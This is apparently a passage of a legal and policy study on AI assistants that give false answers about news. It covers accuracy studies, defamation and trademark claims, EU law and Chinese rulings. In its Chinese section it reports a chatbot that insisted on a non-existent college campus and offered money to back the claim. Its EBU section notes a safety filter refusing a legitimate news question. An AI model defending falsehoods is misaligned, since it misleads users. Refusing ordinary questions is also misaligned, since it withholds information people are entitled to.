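These episodes show that such errors happen, but not how often. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tried to measure their frequency with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, collected answers to the same 30 questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists judged 2,709 of the answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

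The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The figures overlap because one answer could have several problems.

The 45% would include a completely true answer with no link to a source, so it is not the share of false answers, although the headline of EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) suggests that it is. The 20% for accuracy is more relevant here because it covers altered quotations and errors that could materially mislead a reader.

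Sourcing also varied far more between assistants than accuracy did. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two. Without Gemini, the rate was about 18%, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix.

The wording of the questions may explain part of Gemini's result. Each began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often attributed its information to the broadcaster but linked to another source or to none. The journalists noted such incorrect or unverifiable attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Few ordinary users phrase questions this way, so Gemini's usual rate may have been lower.

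Many of the factual errors came from old information. When asked in late May who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one language, although he had died on 21 April. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. The assistants did worse on questions about changing events than on questions about settled facts. Significant problems apart from sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

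The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. One was about the Frosta case, in which a Norwegian doctor was accused of abusing patients. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which called the case one of the country's biggest news stories in recent years, suspected that a safety filter had reacted to the subject of abuse. Training the assistants to refuse more often would therefore reduce errors only if they refused questions they would otherwise get wrong.

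Among answers that BBC journalists judged, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, and accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The earlier round used paid versions of some assistants, so the actual improvement may be larger.

### Newer tests and different yardsticks

The tests from 2026 mostly show better results, though none repeats the broadcasters' method. In February, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about BBC stories, usually less than a day after publication. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly. Four scored above 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. But the questions were multiple-choice, with five options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. The chatbots also did worse in Hindi, at 79%, than in the other five languages, where they scored 89%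 to 91%. They often answered Hindi questions using English pages that gave different details.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with harder questions. In July, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which Euronews (2025) covered, chatbots repeated false claims in about a third of answers. The two results are only loosely comparable because the audit used different stories and a different set of chatbots.

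NPR also compared the AI products with ordinary search, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of those they addressed. A developer facing a negligence claim could use the chatbot result to argue that its product is no more dangerous than the search engines it replaces.

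The company Forum AI found much worse results when it tested four chatbots on election questions. Nearly 36% of the answers contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) counted claims instead of answers. They collected Overviews for popular searches in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims, and compared each with the pages Google cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all claims, and the other 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, though these may still be true.

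An error rate of 11% sounds far better than the broadcasters' 45%, but the two are compatible. Suppose an answer makes five claims, each with an 11% chance of lacking support, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one claim lacks support is

$$1 - 0.89^5 \approx 0.44$$

Real errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would lower the figure, and the two studies used different products and questions. But the example shows how much the result depends on the unit being scored. Suzgun and colleagues would mark the same five-claim answer correct if it got the one detail they had asked about, and NPR would mark it correct if it got the gist right.

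None of these rates describes the assistants people use in December 2026 very well. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced, and the leading developers have also released new models since NPR's test. The tests also concentrate on stories that large organisations covered. Nora Tideswell, the invented ferry treasurer, appears in a local paper and perhaps on a forum. People like her need to know how often assistants misstate stories about them, and an assistant that gets 95% of BBC stories right could do much worse on those.

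Even if error rates fall, the number of people who read false answers may not, because usage is growing. Ten per cent of people in a global survey now get news from AI chatbots, up three points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

### Why defamation law does not fit

Defamation law would do little about most of these errors. Grok's ballot answer described nine states' election rules, not any particular voter, and American governments cannot sue for libel. Laws against deceiving voters usually require intent to deceive, which would be very hard to show when an assistant makes a mistake.

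The false headlines named people, but a defamation claim by those people might still have failed. A report that Mangione had shot himself, though distressing, does not clearly accuse him of anything that would lower his reputation further. Netanyahu could argue that a false report of his arrest was defamatory. In an American court he would have to prove actual malice, and Apple could point out that the warrant for his arrest was real.

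The BBC's position is more interesting because the summary implied that it had published a false story. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court recognised that an invented quotation can damage the reputation of the person supposed to have said it. A broadcaster could try a similar argument, but a reader who believes the headline thinks no worse of the BBC. The damage begins when the reader discovers the mistake and blames the BBC for it.

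The EBU and BBC cite a survey of British adults in which 42% said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Respondents held both the AI developer and the news brand responsible. The survey suggests that such errors harm outlets in general, but a court would want evidence of the harm a particular headline caused a particular outlet.

### Using the outlet's name

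Trademark law is a better fit because it covers likely confusion about who made or approved something, which a false headline under the BBC's name causes. An outlet need not prove actual malice, and Section 230 does not protect developers from trademark claims because the statute exempts intellectual property law. American judges are also more willing to issue injunctions over trademarks than over libel.

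Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* made this argument when they sued the AI search company Perplexity in New York in October 2024. Their complaint is mostly about copyright, but they also allege that Perplexity attached their names to text they never published, which they call a false designation of origin and a dilution of their trademarks. In one of their examples, Perplexity reproduced two paragraphs of a *Post* article and then added five that were not in it. In August 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. That ruling was about where the case belonged and did not test the trademark claims.

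Three months later, another judge in the same court, Colleen McMahon, did consider such a claim. A group of publishers had sued the developer Cohere, alleging among other things that its model generated invented articles under their names. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims, but McMahon let them proceed. As in *Starbuck*, this means only that the allegations were sufficient for the claims to continue.

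English law offers a related claim, and a 1998 case suggests that small print may not defeat it. The politician Alan Clark won against the *Evening Standard* over a parody of his diaries. The newspaper had named the real author, but under a heading and photograph that led many readers to think Clark had written the parody. A court would likewise have to consider whether readers notice Apple's label before they believe the headline.

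The broadcasters' study suggests that outlets would have many examples of assistants misrepresenting their work. In 288 of the 2,709 answers, or nearly 11%, journalists found a significant inaccuracy in how the assistant reproduced their own organisation's work while citing it. The assistants had been told to use that organisation's sources, which must have raised the number. Perplexity found nothing on the site of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. Several assistants invented links to NRK's website, and NRK worried that readers who found the pages missing would think it had deleted stories.

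Sometimes an AI system repeats a false attribution that someone else created. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, it answered that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published such a report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated it. *Le Point* would have an obvious claim against the people who made the video, if it could find them. Its case against Meta is weaker than the BBC's against Apple, because Meta's system repeated a forgery instead of creating one.

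However, a trademark claim protects the outlet's name, not the truth of the story. Apple could have satisfied the BBC's lawyers by showing the Mangione headline without the BBC's name, and readers would still have believed it. A developer worried about these claims might name its sources less often, which would make false answers harder to check.

### What the broadcasters want and what developers say

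The EBU and BBC want developers to reduce errors and regularly publish their results for each language and country. They also want control over how assistants use their journalism, with attribution in an agreed format and prominent links. They would prefer the industry to solve the problem itself, but ask regulators to consider "urgently" how to improve news in AI assistants. In its press release, the EBU says its members are pressing European and national authorities to enforce existing laws, including the duty of very large online services to assess systemic risks. It also calls for continuing independent monitoring.

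Broadcasters have their own interest in some of this, since more prominent links would bring them readers and several are in dispute with developers over the use of their work. The case for publishing error rates does not depend on that interest, because developers could test their assistants every day, while the broadcasters needed 271 journalists to judge one round of answers. A requirement to publish would need a common definition of an error, or each company would choose the measure that made it look best.

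The broadcasters acknowledge that news organisations make mistakes too, but argue that newsrooms are accountable for theirs because they have procedures for identifying, admitting and correcting them. This fairly describes a good broadcaster, but it compares newsrooms at their best with assistants on average. Neither their study nor the one by Suzgun and colleagues tested journalists or ordinary readers on the same questions.

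Google's spokesman, Davis Thompson, objected to NPR's findings on the grounds that the questions were rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. He has a point about rarity, since few people ask about any one piece of Russian propaganda. The context and links are a weaker defence. For example, Meta AI's answer about *Le Point* did not warn until its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

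Anthropic said it welcomed independent feedback, and OpenAI pointed to its published instructions for model behavior, which call for evidence from reliable sources. Microsoft said it encourages users to review the sources. It also stopped Bing from showing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent it. This prevents those errors but doesn't show whether Bing would do better on the next false story. Anyone who repeats the test with the same questions will get a misleadingly good result.

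## European Union rules: the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and product liability

The broadcasters want European authorities to use existing law against errors in AI answers about the news. Three EU laws are the obvious candidates. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks and search engines, and the AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them. Both mostly require developers to follow certain procedures. A new directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, including software, but not for damage to reputation. None of the three requires an assistant to give true answers about current events or gives people a right to have false answers corrected.

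| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | ChatGPT: assess and reduce systemic risks | January 2027 |
| AI Act | Documentation and safety duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (Commission fines from 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act | Tell users they are dealing with an AI; label some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
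| AI Act | Accuracy, for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Product liability | Compensation without proof of fault | Products first sold or supplied from 9 December 2026 |

### Reporting an answer as illegal

Under the notice-and-action procedure in Article 16 of the DSA, a company that stores content for its users must let anyone report a particular item as illegal. The report should explain why the item is illegal and give its exact location, normally a web address. The company must then make a careful decision without undue delay and tell the person who reported it. If the report makes it clear, without detailed legal analysis, that the item is illegal, the company can no longer claim that it did not know and may lose its liability exemption.

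This procedure works reasonably well for Grok's replies on X, which are public posts with their own URLs. Campact, the German group that Grok falsely described as state-funded, could have reported the post to X, which at best would have removed it. Article 16 would not have required X to publish a correction or to make Grok give the correct information in later replies.

The Article 16 procedure is poorly suited to private chats. It covers only hosts, and OpenAI is probably not a host for answers its own system writes. The Munich court held that Google was not a host for its Overviews for the same reason. A private answer also has no public address, and the next user gets newly generated text.

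The report must also concern something illegal, and false statements are often legal. An accusation that Nora Tideswell, the invented ferry treasurer, forged invoices would probably be unlawful as defamation, but giving the wrong ballot deadline usually breaks no law.

### Whether ChatGPT is a search engine

The DSA imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT in this group as a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation.

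The Commission took some time to decide, although OpenAI had disclosed by October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the difficulty was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Under the DSA's definition, a search engine must let users search "in principle, all websites", and it can return results in any format. ChatGPT meets this definition when it searches the web.

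ChatGPT often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people who now use the search feature are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. The Commission has looked at one function when handling other hybrid services, and it designated Snapchat, for example, for its social network and not for its private messages.

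It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI must also assess the answers ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that it might, because Article 34 extends the assessment to "related systems". This seems the better reading, since the same assistant produces both kinds of answer and a user may not notice whether it searched. The narrower reading would leave out answers like the invented story about Mark Walters, which ChatGPT produced without internet access.

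The designation leaves open who counts as the speaker of ChatGPT's answers. The DSA treats a company's duties of care separately from its liability for content, so OpenAI could have a search engine's duties without an intermediary's protection from liability for those answers.

### Assessing risks instead of answers

From January, OpenAI will have to assess at least once a year what risks ChatGPT's search function creates for elections, public health, fundamental rights and media pluralism, among other things. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

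Unlike defamation law, this approach covers errors that don't name anyone. The Commission could ask how often ChatGPT gives voters the wrong polling day and what OpenAI has done about it. But the law sets no maximum error rate. A company that tested its assistant, found errors in 5% of election answers and took sensible precautions might comply and still misinform many people.

The election guidelines that the Commission published in March 2024 come closest to a rule about truth. They recommend that very large services base AI answers about elections on reliable sources, such as the election authorities, measure how accurate those answers are, and warn users about possible errors. The guidelines are not binding, but a service that ignores them has to show that its own measures work equally well. X's decision to direct Grok's users to an official voting site is the kind of measure the guidelines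 recommend.

In the same month the Commission asked eight platforms and search engines, including Microsoft's Bing, how they were managing the risks of generative AI, and it listed hallucinations among those risks. Microsoft's reply did not satisfy the Commission, which sent Bing a legally binding demand for internal documents and data about its AI features on 17 May 2024, three weeks before the European Parliament elections. Microsoft had until 27 May to respond and risked a fine of up to 1% of turnover if it failed to answer properly. The Commission did not order Bing to correct any particular answer, and it does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against Bing over hallucinations.

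In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service. It acted mainly because people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, so this case also had little to do with whether Grok's statements were true. But it shows that the Commission can examine an assistant through the platform that carries it. The Commission could use the same power if a company launched an AI news feature without considering how the feature might misreport an election.

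These cases can be slow. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly for misleading verification badges and poor access for researchers.

Research access may be more useful than fines for reducing errors about the news. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request data from very large services to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for data on answers about an election, so broadcasters would not have to rely only on questions they made up themselves. Researchers without approval can obtain only publicly accessible data, which will not help much with ChatGPT because most of its answers are private.

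### What an AI label tells the reader

Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI. A notice in the terms of use is not enough. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before a person first uses the system is usually enough, but riskier situations may need reminders. The guidelines' examples of subjects on which users are more likely to be misled include health, legal and financial advice, but not news.

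Developers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, so that software can recognise it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave developers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before August.

Another part of Article 50 requires a "deployer", the organisation or person using an AI system professionally, to visibly label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a newspaper website that posts an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it needs no such label, because the Commission does not consider it published, although defamation law would.

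In these guidelines, the Commission defines published text as text available to a fairly large number of unrelated readers, at the same time or one after another. Grok's public replies on X seem to meet this definition. AI Overviews are harder to classify because each person who searches gets their own, though thousands may see much the same wording.

The Commission's guidelines mention fact-checking only as a way to avoid the label. A newspaper can leave the label off if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the text, including its accuracy, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check or a review by another AI system does not count. A publisher may therefore label an AI-written report instead of checking it, and a labelled report complies with Article 50 even if it is false.

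The think tank Interface objects in its *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026) that a label tells users only where the content came from, and that harmless text gets the same label as misleading text. It also cites Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The Commission hopes that the notice will help people decide how far to trust an answer. But a user who reads that police are investigating Tideswell cannot tell from an AI label whether the investigation has ended. A date next to the source would be far more useful, but Article 50 does not require one.

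A voluntary code of practice explains how to do the marking and labelling. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the Commission and the member states' AI board accept it as a way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. Grünecker sees the code as some support for the Berlin court's view of AI search, because it does not assume that developers author everything their models generate. That inference is weak, because the code deals with how to mark text and its drafters did not need to decide who is responsible for what the text says. Interface endorses the principle that a label should not affect whether the content is illegal.

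### Duties on the model, and a complaint that goes nowhere

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers must document how they built and tested the models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

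False answers could in principle be a systemic risk, since the Act defines the term broadly enough to include serious effects on society. In practice, developers follow another voluntary code, which the Commission published in July 2025. It lists four risks to assess in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to false answers, but it means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, which does not describe an assistant that names the wrong winner of an election because it relied on an old article. A developer may still have to consider such errors as an additional risk, but the code sets no target for accuracy.

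Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to influence how people vote. A general assistant that answers questions about an election does not fall into this category merely because its mistakes might affect somebody's vote. The classification depends on the developer's intended purpose, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as a campaign tool. Even for listed systems, the amendments postponed the accuracy requirement until December 2027.

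Anyone who thinks a developer has broken the AI Act can complain under Article 85, even if they have suffered no harm. Complaints normally go to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow EU rules. But since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises assistants whose developer also made the underlying model, and those that are part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both conditions. A regional newspaper that builds a chatbot on someone else's model would ordinarily still answer to its national authority.

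The AI Office can inspect a developer's offices, demand explanations of how a system works and order the company to keep relevant data. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 or the duties on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office must answer within four months if a national authority asks it to look into a case, but the amendments set no such deadline for requests from members of the public.

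These powers would do little for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. His complaint would have to identify a breach of the AI Act, and a false answer is not in itself a breach. He might succeed if OpenAI had failed to tell users that ChatGPT was an AI, but OpenAI would then have to add the notice without having to correct the false story.

### Software as a product, but not the sentence

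At first sight, product liability law would suit someone in Walters's position much better, because it does not require proof of fault. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The EU's 1985 rules left it unclear whether software was a product, but its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as one.

The new rules cover products that companies first put on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May from 9 December, which would have excluded products launched that day. Assistants released before the cutoff are a harder case because their developers keep replacing the model behind the same name. A claimant would probably have to argue that a later version had changed enough to count as a new product.

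The directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of use, though the court still considers warnings when deciding what level of safety people could expect. A company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, but a developer can hardly use this defence for hallucinations in general, because its own warnings describe them.

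Walters lost partly because he had no expert and no evidence of a better design, so rules like these might have helped him. But his claim would still have failed because the directive does not cover damage to reputation. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that purely financial losses and violations of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Companies cannot claim, so a German firm in Wolf River's position would get nothing under it for cancelled contracts. Member states may not add reputation to the list, although they can protect it under other laws.

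A person made ill by a false accusation could claim compensation in limited cases. According to the preamble, the harm must affect the person's general state of health, be certified by a doctor and be of a kind that could require therapy, so distress alone is not enough. If Holmen had developed severe depression after neighbours read the false story that he had killed his children, he could in theory claim for the illness and for the income he lost because of it.

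OpenAI would then argue that information is not a product. The preamble excludes the content of digital files such as e-books, and the EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar result for print in 2021. An Austrian newspaper column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a woman who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

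The comparison is imperfect because wrong advice does not make a newspaper defective as a physical object. An assistant's software generates the advice, so a dangerous answer may well be evidence that the software malfunctioned. But if courts accepted this argument for every false answer, the exclusion of information would mean very little for AI systems. Courts will probably face the question first in a case about medical advice, where the injury is obvious, rather than one about the news.

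### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have applied to any harm that national law recognises, which could include lost contracts and damage to reputation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

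A person harmed by an AI system often cannot show how a developer's carelessness led to a particular output. The proposed directive would therefore have let courts presume that link if the claimant proved that the developer had broken a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. The developer could have rebutted the presumption.

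Suppose the Munich publishers had sued Google for lost sales after it ignored their complaint about the subscription scam story. They might have proved that a careful company would have compared the Overview with its sources. Google could have argued that the story would have reappeared anyway, since its system generates a new text each time, but the presumption would have made Google prove it.

The proposal would, however, have given only limited help to people suing over assistants' answers. Claimants could have demanded documents only about high-risk systems, and most assistants that answer questions about the news are not high-risk. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Claimants would still have had to establish the developer's fault, the point on which Walters had the least evidence. The withdrawal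 therefore mainly affected people who could prove fault, who lost some help with causation.

### A mayor who did not win

Suppose that in March 2027 the invented European city of Varnholm elects Elin Sorde as mayor. At ten in the evening, a news site reports that her opponent, Tomas Reck, is ahead in an early count. The next morning, ChatGPT tells users that Reck has won.

Under the DSA, nobody can get the answer removed as illegal content, because it breaks no law and appears only in private chats. OpenAI should have considered elections in its risk assessment, and a good assessment might have led it to direct users to the city's official results. If it had not done so, the Commission could ask why. But a single mayoral election is weak evidence of a systemic risk, and Sorde could be well into her term before the Commission reached a decision.

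OpenAI has probably complied with the AI Act if it told users that ChatGPT is an AI and put the required hidden mark in the text. A local website that published the answer would have to label it or have someone check it. Checking would help readers much more, since one phone call to the city would reveal the mistake, but the website could choose the label instead.

Product liability law does not cover the loss of a hotel owner who paid for Reck's victory party, because that loss is only financial. If one of Reck's supporters injured a vote counter because he believed officials had stolen the election, the injury would be a kind of damage the law covers. The attacker's role would not by itself reduce OpenAI's liability. The counter would still have to persuade a court that a false election result is a defect in software and not just false information, and that the defect caused the attack.

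Sorde could ask OpenAI for a correction under data protection law, since whether she won is information about her, but the voters have no such right. OpenAI could fix the answer the same morning by ranking the final count above the early report, but the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and product liability law would not require it to.

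## China: a statutory duty to correct, and the Hangzhou ruling

China's rules come closer to a duty to correct false answers than the three European laws do. Since August 2023, a developer that discovers unlawful content in its assistant's answers has had to stop generating it, fix the model and tell the authorities. The duty doesn't cover false statements that are lawful, as many are, and it can cover true ones that the state forbids. Chinese courts have also decided two lawsuits over hallucinations. A man lost his suit over false information he received about a college, and a lawyer whom Baidu's search engine described as a convicted criminal won an apology.

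### What the 2023 measures require

China's rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven central government bodies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued them jointly, so they are administrative rules, not a law passed by the legislature. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China.

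Article 4(5) requires developers to take "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable. A draft from April 2023 required the content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version requires effort instead, much as the accuracy principle in European data protection law requires reasonable steps.

Article 14 requires a developer that finds illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, make corrections through measures such as further training, and report to the regulator. The April draft gave developers three months to retrain the model so that the content would not return, but the final text sets no deadline. Under Article 15, developers must also run an easy-to-use complaints channel, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the outcome of their complaints. Users can also complain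 to the regulator.

Suppose a Chinese assistant said that Nora Tideswell, the invented ferry treasurer, had forged invoices. Article 4(4) prohibits infringing people's reputations, so Article 14 would require the developer to fix its model and inform the regulator once it found out. The measures don't require the developer to tell the people who had read the accusation. If the assistant instead gave the wrong departure time for her ferries, the answer would probably be lawful, and Article 14 would not apply.

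Article 9 makes developers responsible as "producers" of online content. Chinese regulators can start from this rule, while American and German judges have had to work out whether an AI summary is the developer's own statement. Penalties range from a warning to an order to suspend the service. Courts decide compensation under China's Civil Code.

### The campus that did not exist

On 29 June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, and it described a campus that the college did not have. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, give the fullest account of what followed. When Liang told the chatbot it was wrong, it insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was false. After he pasted in admissions information from the college's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue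 in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

He did, asking for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025 and neither side appealed.

Liang also argued that the company owed him the money its chatbot had promised. The court held that an AI has no legal personality, so it cannot make a promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. The promise could still have bound the company if the company had used the chatbot to express its intentions, but the company had not programmed the offer or indicated that it would stand by whatever the model generated. The court also did not think people could reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise of this kind.

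This seems right for a general chatbot offering money to settle an argument. It would be less convincing if a company used a chatbot to explain its own terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The airline provided the chatbot to answer such questions, so the passenger had good reason to trust it.

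Liang also argued that the false information itself had harmed him. Chinese law makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but the court held that the chatbot was a service, so Liang had to show fault. The court saw no workable way to inspect the quality of a chatbot that answers questions about anything. It added that wrong information is not usually highly dangerous, that developers have limited ability to predict or control each answer, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

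The point about inspection is weaker than it looks, because a court could compare chatbots using the kind of accuracy tests that researchers already run on news questions. The argument about danger is better, at least for errors about a college campus. Liang would also have lost under the EU's new directive, which classifies software as a product but does not cover purely financial loss.

### The care a developer must take

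The Hangzhou court described three levels of care. A developer has a strict duty to screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and must do so immediately in certain situations where important interests are at stake. For ordinary accuracy, it must use the technical methods common in its industry, such as retrieval.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains that the court read Article 4(5) as a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. The court considered it technically impossible to check the accuracy of every answer. The company had placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval, so the court found no fault.

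As in *Walters*, the industry largely sets its own standard. But the Hangzhou court named a method that developers should use, and it said the standard changes with the technology. A chatbot without retrieval that meets the standard today might therefore not meet it in a few years.

The court could have examined more closely what happened after Liang objected. The chatbot repeated the disputed claim and backed it with an offer of money. It is reasonable to expect a developer to make its chatbot search again when a user says it is wrong. However, telling a chatbot it is wrong is not the same as notifying the company, and Song and Wu do not describe any complaint through the company's own channel.

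Liang would probably have lost anyway. He said the error had made him miss the chance to apply and spend money checking the facts, but he produced no evidence of either. The court also found that the false answer had not really influenced his decision. It noted that he claimed only a financial loss, and Chinese law protects purely financial interests less readily than reputation or property. In such cases, a court looks for a breach of a duty of care before it treats the conduct as unlawful.

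### A lawyer with a bomber's name

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, did have his reputation at stake. In September 2024 he noticed that Baidu's search suggestions linked his name with prison. He wrote to Baidu's legal department on 27 September and also complained through hotlines and by email. Three days later he searched for how many years "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had been sentenced to. Baidu's AI generated an answer that he had been sentenced to three years for causing an explosion, displayed next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe.

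The AI had found a real judgment against another man named Li Xiaoliang. Keene and the Munich publishers had similar problems, but this case was clearer because the photograph left no doubt about which man the answer described. A search about his release from prison had produced a much better answer, which said there was no record that he had ever been jailed.

Baidu argued that its information came from other websites, that Li's question had steered the answer, and that hallucinations were unavoidable at this early stage of the technology. Li replied that he had only clicked on a question Baidu itself suggested. The court found Baidu at fault because its AI had combined the text and the photograph. It did not hold Baidu liable for the search suggestions, a distinction the Munich court would probably accept. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling in 2026.

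According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Li asked for 150,000 yuan for lost working time, damages for distress and an apology at the top of Baidu's homepage for eight months. He got a written apology and no money. The court took into account that the technology was young and that Baidu had tried to fix the problem afterwards. Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, praised this restraint and contrasted it with large awards abroad. That contrast is doubtful for false AI answers, since no court has yet awarded damages to any of the American or German plaintiffs discussed above.

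Li may also have benefited from a generous view of publication. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026) that Chinese law also requires publication to a third party. Li found this answer himself. Other people could easily have clicked on the same suggested question, but the published accounts do not name anyone who did.

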